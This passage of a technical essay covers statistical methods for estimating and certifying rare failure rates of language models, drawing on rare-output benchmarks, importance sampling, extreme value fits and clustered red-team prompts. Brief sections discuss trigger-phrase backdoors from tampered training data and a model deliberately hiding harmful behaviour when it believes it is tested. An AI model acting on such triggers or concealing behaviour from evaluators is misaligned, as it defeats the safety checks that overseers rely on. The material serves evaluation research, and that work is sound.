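Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove how well this works. Each group average lies within 2σ/√(n/k) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The median can be further off only if at least half the groups are, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives an error of at most about

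σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the ordinary average, a finite variance guarantees only σ/√(nδ). The table gives the guaranteed error in units of σ/√n.

| Chance of a larger error, δ | Ordinary average | Median of means | Ordinary average, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 31,600 | 26 | 6.1 |

The ordinary average has the better guarantee up to about 99.4% confidence, so median-of-means helps mainly above that level. Lugosi and Mendelson also show that no method can guarantee an error below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with finite variance, so another method could improve on the median-of-means guarantee by at most a factor of 5.7. If the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, a version of median-of-means can still work, but its error shrinks more slowly. For a Pareto tail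 with α = 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many observations, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

Resistance to extreme values is a drawback when estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe. In the example with a loss of 10⁹ dollars, σ is about a million dollars. With 100,000 tests and 99% confidence, the evaluator would use 37 groups and take the median of the group averages as the estimate. That median would be zero unless at least 19 groups contained a loss, so the estimate would be zero even if the tests caught the catastrophe once. The evaluator would need about 26 million tests for the estimate to be more likely than not to exceed zero. The guarantee still holds for an estimate of zero, because the true average is only 1,000 dollars and the guarantee allows an error of about 38,000. It also requires the evaluator to know σ.

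### Failures with a separate cause

Heavy tails usually produce near misses, like the 31 scores beyond four standard deviations in the Student-t example. Some failures produce none because they have nothing to do with the ordinary variation in scores. Suppose a model behaves well unless a request contains a particular phrase, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data. Its failure rate is

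p = (1 − ε) × p₀ + ε × p₁

where ε is the share of requests that contain the phrase, p₀ is the failure rate without it and p₁ is the failure rate with it.

Scores from requests without the phrase can help an evaluator estimate p₀, but they contain no information about ε or p₁, since an otherwise identical model without the trigger would produce the same scores. Replacing the normal curve with a heavier one therefore doesn't solve the problem. Extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations, can't solve it either if none of those observations came from a triggered request. A Pareto curve might give a larger and safer figure than the normal curve, but the data would not justify it.

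Bahadur and Savage's proof uses the same kind of mixture, adding a very different distribution with a weight so small that a sample of any given size will probably contain nothing from it. The rare part can still change the mean in their proof because its values are enormous. Here it contributes ε × p₁ to the failure rate, and that product can't exceed ε, so a count of failures in independent draws from real use still bounds the whole failure rate, including failures caused by triggers.

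That limit holds only while ε stays the same. If the trigger is a string of ten random digits, ordinary users will almost never type it, and the measured failure rate will be essentially p₀ after any practical number of tests. Once someone publishes the string, ε can rise from near zero to a few percent in a day, even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator then needs other evidence, such as from searching the training data or examining the network itself.

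## How accurate was Gaussian extrapolation where the true rates were known?

Researchers tested Gaussian extrapolation on small language models with known rare-output rates, and it was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The known rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, far below the rates of 5% and higher at which Levy and Perl compared RoMA with exact answers.

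### The benchmark

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. These models always choose the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness in the output comes from the input. In place of a failure, the paper used the output of one particular target token, which need not be harmful.

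The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. A program draws each token independently, except for some fixed parts. Most inputs are therefore nonsense, but anyone can generate as many as they like.

To measure the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution, all with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, a token with a rate of 10⁻⁷ has less than a 1% chance of appearing even once, so counting its appearances would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

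### A normal curve fitted to the logits

Gaussian Logit Difference works much like RoMA. For each input, the evaluator subtracts the largest logit from the target token's logit. The difference is zero if the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. The evaluator then fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to these differences and estimates the rate as Q(−μ/σ).

In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced Q with a formula that has four adjustable constants:

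exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

With a = 1/√2 and the other constants at zero, this is exp(−z²/2), the Chernoff bound for a normal variable. But Wu and Hilton chose the constants to match the true rates of the target tokens as closely as possible, so the result is no longer a bound. The fit also gave the method help that no evaluator would have in practice, since anyone who knew the true rates would not need to estimate them. (To avoid testing a fit on its own data, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.)

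Even with this help, the Gaussian estimates were typically off by a factor of 11 or 12. A constant guess, which gives every token in a distribution the same rate, was typically off by a factor of 13 or 14. On Wu and Hilton's main measure of error, the Gaussian estimates were 3% to 5% better than the constant guess on average, but they were worse in two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution.

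Sampling error can't explain the method's errors. If the gaps had been normally distributed, 65,536 samples would have been enough to estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10%. The fit would have corrected most of any error that was the same for every token, such as estimates that were always 100 times too low. The remaining error varied from token to token, so multiplying every estimate by the same safety factor would not make the method accurate.

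### Recombining samples and changing the inputs

Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better without assuming a normal curve. It splits each sample's activations, the 512 numbers the network produces just before it calculates the logits, into two parts. The first is the component along a single direction, chosen because a relatively small move that way makes the model output the target token. The second is everything else. The method then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated rate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

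Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, both values occur together once in 100 million inputs, so 65,536 samples will almost certainly not include a case where the model outputs the target. But the samples will contain six or seven unusual values of each part, and combining them gives about 43 successes among the 4.3 billion artificial samples, which matches the true rate.

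The method's weakness is that it assumes the parts are independent. It rescales the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. If the two unusual values in the example always occurred together, the true rate would be 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻⁸. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off short of importance sampling's, which they attribute to the independence assumption. The method also helps little when the rare behavior depends almost entirely on one part, because the sample must then contain the rare values of that part.

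Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a new distribution in which the target token is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, an occurrence of the token on that input counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average whatever the shape of the tail.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. The token-by-token version makes individual input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's logit. The random-walk version changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates were too high or too low, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. They adjusted the output of all the methods to the true rates in a similar way.

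| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The token-by-token version got worse as the models got larger, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

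Both versions give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse. No search would find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives its probability immediately. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that model the activations, even though those methods performed worse here.

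### A heavier tail for the activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. This method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the largest other logit. It keeps the highest-scoring 40% and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take the score back below the cut-off, and repeats these steps until the target has the highest logit. If 40% survive each round, a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is a little under 10⁻⁹.

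The random moves soon reach activations more extreme than any in the original sample, so the method requires an assumption about how common those are. Parulekar and Liu assumed that each rescaled activation independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. When they used a normal distribution with otherwise matching settings, the median loss (their measure of error) was 5.12 times higher. They made this comparison on tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are more common than those in the benchmark.

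In a smaller test on rarer tokens, the normal assumption failed badly. Parulekar and Liu estimated the rates of 12 difficult target tokens for the hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model under different assumed tails, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

| Assumed distribution of each activation | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
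| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

The choice mattered much less for Python code and English words, so the normal curve does not always fail this badly. But a heavier tail does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. The method's standard setting of five degrees of freedom still produced one very low estimate. That estimate was no longer very low when Parulekar and Liu used a version of the Student-t distribution in which the activations tend to be extreme together, so treating them as independent was probably part of the problem, as it was for Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

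Running the method again would not reveal these errors, because an evaluator could get nearly the same answer each time and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for 264 tokens, including some with especially low estimates. Estimates for the same token typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less. Across tokens, the errors varied by a factor of 5 to about 1,300, depending on the model and the inputs.

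### How much an underestimate should cost

The best method depends on how heavily the scoring penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton's main measure is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true rate and q is the estimate. An estimate 1,000 times too low scores 992, while one 1,000 times too high scores only 5.9. An estimate of zero would score infinity. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton's adjustment adds a small constant to each estimate, but choosing the constant again requires the true rates.

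Parulekar and Liu designed a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the estimates without adjusting them. Both versions of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so they did much worse than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which reversed Wu and Hilton's ranking. Parulekar and Liu also improved Quadratic Logit Decomposition's results by fixing a bug in its published code, but the zeros were the main problem for importance sampling.

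Their measure also lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The table gives the average loss of the two activation methods with about equal penalties for both kinds of error, and with a heavier penalty for underestimates, as in Wu and Hilton's measure. Lower is better, and only figures under the same penalty are comparable.

| Penalty | Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
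|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | 1 layer | 67 | 17 |
| About equal | 2 layers | 54 | 51 |
| About equal | 4 layers | 47 | 28 |
| Higher for underestimates | 1 layer | 8 | 670 |
| Higher for underestimates | 2 layers | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Higher for underestimates | 4 layers | 857 | 4,547 |

Multilevel splitting performs best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though its lead is less consistent without the tokens whose true rates are least certain. Quadratic Logit Decomposition performs best when underestimates are penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

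The higher penalty for underestimates matters more for certification, because an underestimate could get an unsafe system approved. Even a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper limit. For hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model, the average loss of Quadratic Logit Decomposition was about 14,600. An overestimate in this range of rates can't have a loss much above 20, so at least one estimate must have been more than 10,000 times too low.

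### Networks with random weights

The normal distribution describes untrained networks much better. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026; not the Wu of Wu and Hilton) studied simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Each number inside such a network is a sum of many others multiplied by random weights, so the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal, and it gets closer to normal as the network gets wider.

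The method corrects for what remains by tracking quantities called cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures skewness. For a normal distribution, the third and all higher cumulants are zero. The method uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes the cumulants, without running any inputs through the network.

Wu and colleagues tested Gaussian extrapolation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, estimating the probability that a given number in the last layer exceeds 3. With three cumulants and about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the error was under 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, counting how often the number exceeds 3 in 5,695 runs would almost always give zero. The method was more accurate than the alternatives almost down to 2 × 10⁻⁸, but for small enough probabilities no method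 was much better than estimating zero.

One of the alternatives was a normal curve with mean and variance estimated from samples, much like Gaussian Logit Difference. It was more accurate than counting but less accurate than both methods that included the third cumulant, and most of its error came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. So the normal tail needed correcting even in a network where the central limit theorem applies well. The error measure was also more lenient than those in the language-model benchmark. An estimate 1,000 times too low has an error of 99.9%, almost the same as an estimate of zero, but it receives a very heavy penalty under Wu and Hilton's measure.

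Trained networks are harder because training adjusts the weights together to perform a task, so the weights no longer behave like independent random numbers. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. They suggest that a method for trained networks may have to treat the weights as partly structured and partly random, and might need a record of how training produced them.

The Alignment Research Center gives a simple example of structure that a layer-by-layer description misses. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that describes each layer only by a probability distribution doesn't record how the first answer depended on the input. It therefore treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates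 a 50% chance of a match.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones, even at very small sizes. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny trained networks. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the Center would consider it a major research breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling by analysing the network's structure. The random networks in the rare-event test were far larger, with more than 250,000 weights.

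### Estimates without an upper limit

The language-model tests are much narrower than a safety evaluation. They cover models with at most four layers, inputs made of independent tokens, and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu add that nobody has tested whether their results hold for models of modern size. These limits make it hard to predict the size of the errors on a current model, but they give no reason to expect a normal curve to be more accurate there.

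None of these methods gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Parulekar and Liu say this about multilevel splitting, partly because it reaches extreme activations that real text may never produce. An evaluator could multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but even a factor of 1,000 would have been too small for the Gaussian estimates of 11 of the 12 hexadecimal tokens. For a new type of failure, nobody would know how large the factor needed to be.

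A rough estimate may still help find dangerous models. The Alignment Research Center argues that a model that deliberately hides harmful behaviour would sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, and would therefore act catastrophically far more often than a harmless model. A rough estimate could then tell the two apart, as long as its errors were smaller than the difference between their failure rates. This is a reasonable goal for research, but a certificate needs a bound on the failure rate that holds even when the estimate is poor.

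In the benchmark, only the counts that Wu and Hilton used as true rates could support a certificate. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Four appearances give an exact 95% upper limit of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ on the rate, without any assumption about the logits or activations.

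## How unevenly is failure spread across prompts, and can the worst cases be forecast?

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, each prompt produced the target either every time or never. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, so its overall failure rate is an average of per-prompt failure rates over everything users send. If a few prompts cause most of the failures, a test can easily miss them. Researchers have tried to forecast the worst prompts from the ones they tested, but the forecasts depend on the shape of another tail, that of the distribution of failure rates across prompts.

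### Ten thousand answers to the same prompt

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
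|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have made Llama-3.1-8B look safe on more than 98% of requests. The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

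Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would get at least one flag in 10,000 answers even from a model that never failed. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% suggests that false alarms are rarer, since a rate of two in 100,000 would be enough to produce it. Most of Llama's 74% is therefore real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

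The wording of a request can affect the risk of failure as much as the number of times it is repeated. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword each of 313 requests in 25 ways that different users might type. It refused to reword four of them. For one request about xenophobia, the estimated failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never failed, the average over all 26 versions would be about 1%, or about 80,000 times the rate for the original.

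The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked the worst rewordings with fresh answers on a subset of 100 requests. With the original wording, at least one of 100 answers was harmful for 11% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 5% with Phi-4 and 17% with Qwen2.5-7B. With the worst rewording, the shares were 61%, 31% and 64%, so noise in the estimates doesn't fully explain the large effect of wording.

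### How importance sampling works

Most of the rates for rewordings come from importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used to find rare inputs. Angell and colleagues apply it to rare answers. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and each answer gets a weight:

weight = (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered copy)

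Each harmful answer sampled from the altered copy gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability that the original gives that answer and q is the probability that the altered copy does. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Since each harmful answer makes up an expected share q of the samples, its expected contribution is q × p/q = p, so the estimate is right on average.

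Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 10⁻⁴, an altered copy gives them with probability 20%, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. In 500 samples from the copy, about 100 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10⁻⁴, the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

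The method can go wrong if the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original's failures are of a type that the copy produces only once in a million answers. Five hundred samples will almost certainly miss this type, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If one such failure does appear, its weight is 50, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low, and these low estimates are similar.

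For this reason, importance sampling alone doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate. An evaluator could cap the weights at 10 by drawing one in ten samples from the original model. But a type of failure that the copy never produces would appear only in those samples. A limit that allows for such failures can't be lower than the limit obtained by counting failures in those samples alone.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary counts from 10,000 answers per request. The estimates agreed closely with the counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000, so it provides little evidence of accuracy for rates far below 10⁻⁴. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of being left out, and if it is kept, its count gives a rate at least ten times too high. The published estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹²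 for one request to Phi-4 is therefore unconfirmed.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it was tested only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) presents another way to sample rare outputs. Angell and colleagues say this second method was tested mainly on the readability of children's stories.

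### What uneven failure does to a certificate

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, so the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴. An evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and samples 1,000 answers to each, for a total of 100,000 answers. The chance that none of the 100 prompts is one that can fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

All 100,000 answers then pass. If the evaluator treats them as independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the true rate. The procedure's nominal confidence level is 95%, but its upper limit falls below the true rate at least 90% of the time.

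Without any assumption about how the failures are spread, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, the same as for 100 prompts with one answer each. A system that always failed on 2.9% of prompts would pass this test about 5% of the time, however many answers the evaluator sampled per prompt. With 100,000 different prompts and one answer to each, the evaluator would expect ten failures from the original system and have a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none. A new prompt is therefore more useful than another answer to an old one for measuring the overall failure rate, though repeated answers help show how the failures are spread.

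Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. In the example, ρ is about 0.1 and m is 1,000, so the design effect is about 101. The 100,000 answers are therefore equivalent to about 990 independent ones, which raises the limit to 0.3%.

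Each prompt counts as at most 1/ρ independent answers, or ten in this case, however many answers the evaluator samples. The same limit applies to repeated ratings from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

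Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.1, that model lowers the limit to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. But the rates may not follow a beta distribution. If 1% of prompts failed 10% of the time and the rest never failed, ρ would still be about 0.1, but the overall rate would be 10⁻³, which is above the limit. That system would pass the test 37% of the time.

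A larger difficulty is that ρ is unknown, and a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it. Every prompt then has the same score, so the clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a widely used correction for grouped questions, is exactly zero. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from an earlier model that failed more often, or assume the worst case.

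Published reports often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per response would be 0.24% if each of the four prompts had one bad response, and 1.2% if all five responses to each were bad. The card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, though it mentions one prompt on which about half of the responses were bad.

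### The limit laws for extreme values

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate how bad the worst prompts are without seeing them. It does for the largest of many values what the central limit theorem does for their sum. Take the largest of n independent values, and shift and rescale it as n grows. If its distribution settles down to any limit other than a single fixed value, that limit has the form

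H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ depends on the tail of the original distribution. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, and for a Pareto distribution ξ is 1/α. A negative ξ means the values have a maximum. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for normal, exponential and lognormal values.

In the exponential case, a single value exceeds t with probability exp(−t), so it exceeds ln n + x with probability exp(−x)/n. The chance that none of n independent values does so is (1 − exp(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−exp(−x)) as n grows.

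The same theory describes the scores above a high cutoff u. For most familiar distributions, the chance that a score above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a scale. This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and at ξ = 0 it becomes exp(−y/β). The evaluator chooses u, fits ξ and β to the scores above it, and multiplies by the share of scores above u. The data then determine how heavy the tail is, while a fitted normal curve fixes this in advance.

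However, the answer depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scores lie above a cutoff of 56, the fitted scale is 4, and failure begins at 100, as in the earlier example with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The failure threshold is 44 points above the cutoff, or 11 times the scale.

| Shape ξ | Forecast failure rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
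| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

With ξ = −0.1, the fitted curve ends at a score of 96, so failure appears impossible. With ξ = 0.1, the forecast is about one failure in 33,000 uses. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the cutoff. For 500 scores this is 0.045, about the gap between neighbouring rows of the table. An estimate of ξ = 0 would therefore have a 95% range from about −0.09 to 0.09, and the forecast failure rate across that range runs from practically zero to about one in 50,000 uses.

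Knowing the correct limit doesn't solve the problem either. If these scores were exactly normal, the true failure rate would be 10⁻⁹ and the correct limiting shape would be ξ = 0. The forecast with ξ = 0 would still be about 850 times too high, because a cutoff of 56 is far from the limit.

### Three ways to misread a tail

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily a fitted tail shape, ξ, can mislead. The study scored text from four open models with a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect was almost certainly chance. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 scores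 above the cutoff from each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if 5% of scores lie above it.

The large values of ξ were misleading because they suggest an extremely heavy tail, which a score between 0 and 1 can't have. When Zhou replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit, the estimates of ξ at a higher cutoff fell to between −0.18 and 0.

The choice of cutoff caused another false result. Zhou compared the models at five cutoffs, and two models appeared to have clearly different tails at one cutoff but not at the other four. An evaluator who tried several cutoffs and reported the most reassuring result could, even unintentionally, make a system look much safer than it is.

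### How many samples a tail fit needs

An evaluator who knows the right family of distributions can estimate a very small probability with surprisingly few samples. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how many samples are needed to get within 10% of the true probability p with 95% confidence. Counting how often the event occurs takes about 480/p samples by the paper's figures. If the distribution is known to be normal with unknown mean and standard deviation, or to be exponential or Pareto, the number grows only with the square of ln(1/p).

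The table gives their figure for counting. The other columns use the standard large-sample formulas for the error in each fit.

| True probability | Counting | Normal fit | Exponential or Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 480,000 | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 480 million | 116,000 | 73,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 480 billion | 277,000 | 165,000 |

The heavy-tailed Pareto distribution is no harder to fit than the exponential if its minimum value is known. Dividing a Pareto variable by its minimum and taking the logarithm gives an exponential variable, so the same calculation fits both.

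These numbers apply only if the assumed distribution family is right. Ahn and colleagues give an example with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ under a normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data. More samples make each estimate more precise but don't bring the two closer together.

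The generalized Pareto distribution requires a weaker assumption, but much of the reduction in sample size disappears. Ahn and colleagues found that, with a common way of estimating the shape, the fit needed more samples than counting for probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ and above, even when the data came from that distribution. When the tail of the data only approached the generalized Pareto shape, over a billion samples were not enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁶ to within 10% at any cutoff they tried, while counting would have needed about half a billion.

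A safety evaluator may not need 10% accuracy, and a rougher estimate would take fewer samples. But the comparison removes the main practical argument for fitting a tail between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², where Ahn and colleagues say researchers commonly fit one.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to the per-prompt failure rates themselves. They test a few hundred prompts and forecast the highest rate among tens of thousands. The steps are:

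1. Measure the failure rate p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Assign the highest a tail probability S of about 1/m, the next 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For n future prompts, find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n, and convert it back to a failure rate with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

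The conversion in step 2 avoids the problem of bounded scores, because ψ can take any value. A rate of one in a million becomes −2.6, 50% becomes 0.37, and 90% becomes 2.25. Fitting a straight line assumes that the tail of ψ is exponential, which is the ξ = 0 case. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and by checking it against data, but they don't prove it.

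Suppose the line passes through a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight, it falls to two thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%. For the worst in 100,000 it is 1.7%, and for the worst in a million it is 6.5%. An evaluator who had seen no rate above one in 10,000 would therefore expect some users to send a prompt that fails fairly often.

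The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one particular sentence, or one key word in it, so that they didn't have to sample thousands of answers to every request. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

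They also tried a lognormal fit, which assumes that −ln p is lognormal. This is the same as fitting a normal curve to all the ψ scores, so the comparison is another test of Gaussian extrapolation. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was too high or too low, calculated from the average errors on a log scale.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
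| Highest per-prompt rate | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a set rate | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The normal curve did worst at forecasting the share of prompts above a set rate, which is the forecast most like a certificate. It also underestimated the highest per-prompt rate, the more dangerous error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. A normal curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects typical prompts, which are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones. With only 100 test prompts and 10,000 future ones, the two methods were about equally accurate. A larger test set made the line more accurate but barely helped the normal curve.

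The line's errors are still large for a safety claim. Its forecast of the highest rate was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

The forecasts were much better in a smaller experiment that measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained the key word. They were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, over at most 10,000 prompts. The experiment excluded subjects on which the model already failed at least half the time on some prompt. Many of the remaining rates were still high enough to measure with 100 answers each, so the forecasts were less likely to be wrong by a large factor.

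No version of the method gives an upper limit. A forecast that is too low 34% of the time can't serve as a 95% limit, and Jones and colleagues leave measures of uncertainty to future work. The same data support a weaker claim without a fitted line. If 1,000 independently drawn prompts all have failure rates below 1%, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such prompts have rates of 1% or more, but it doesn't limit how high those rates are.

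Angell and colleagues also predict the worst case on unseen prompts, without extending a curve. If a share F of test prompts have failure rates of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is about 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was an easy test, because nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. It shows that some wordings of a request can predict the risk from other wordings, but it doesn't show that the method works for new requests. The method also can't forecast a failure rate higher than any in the test set.

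### When the straight line fails

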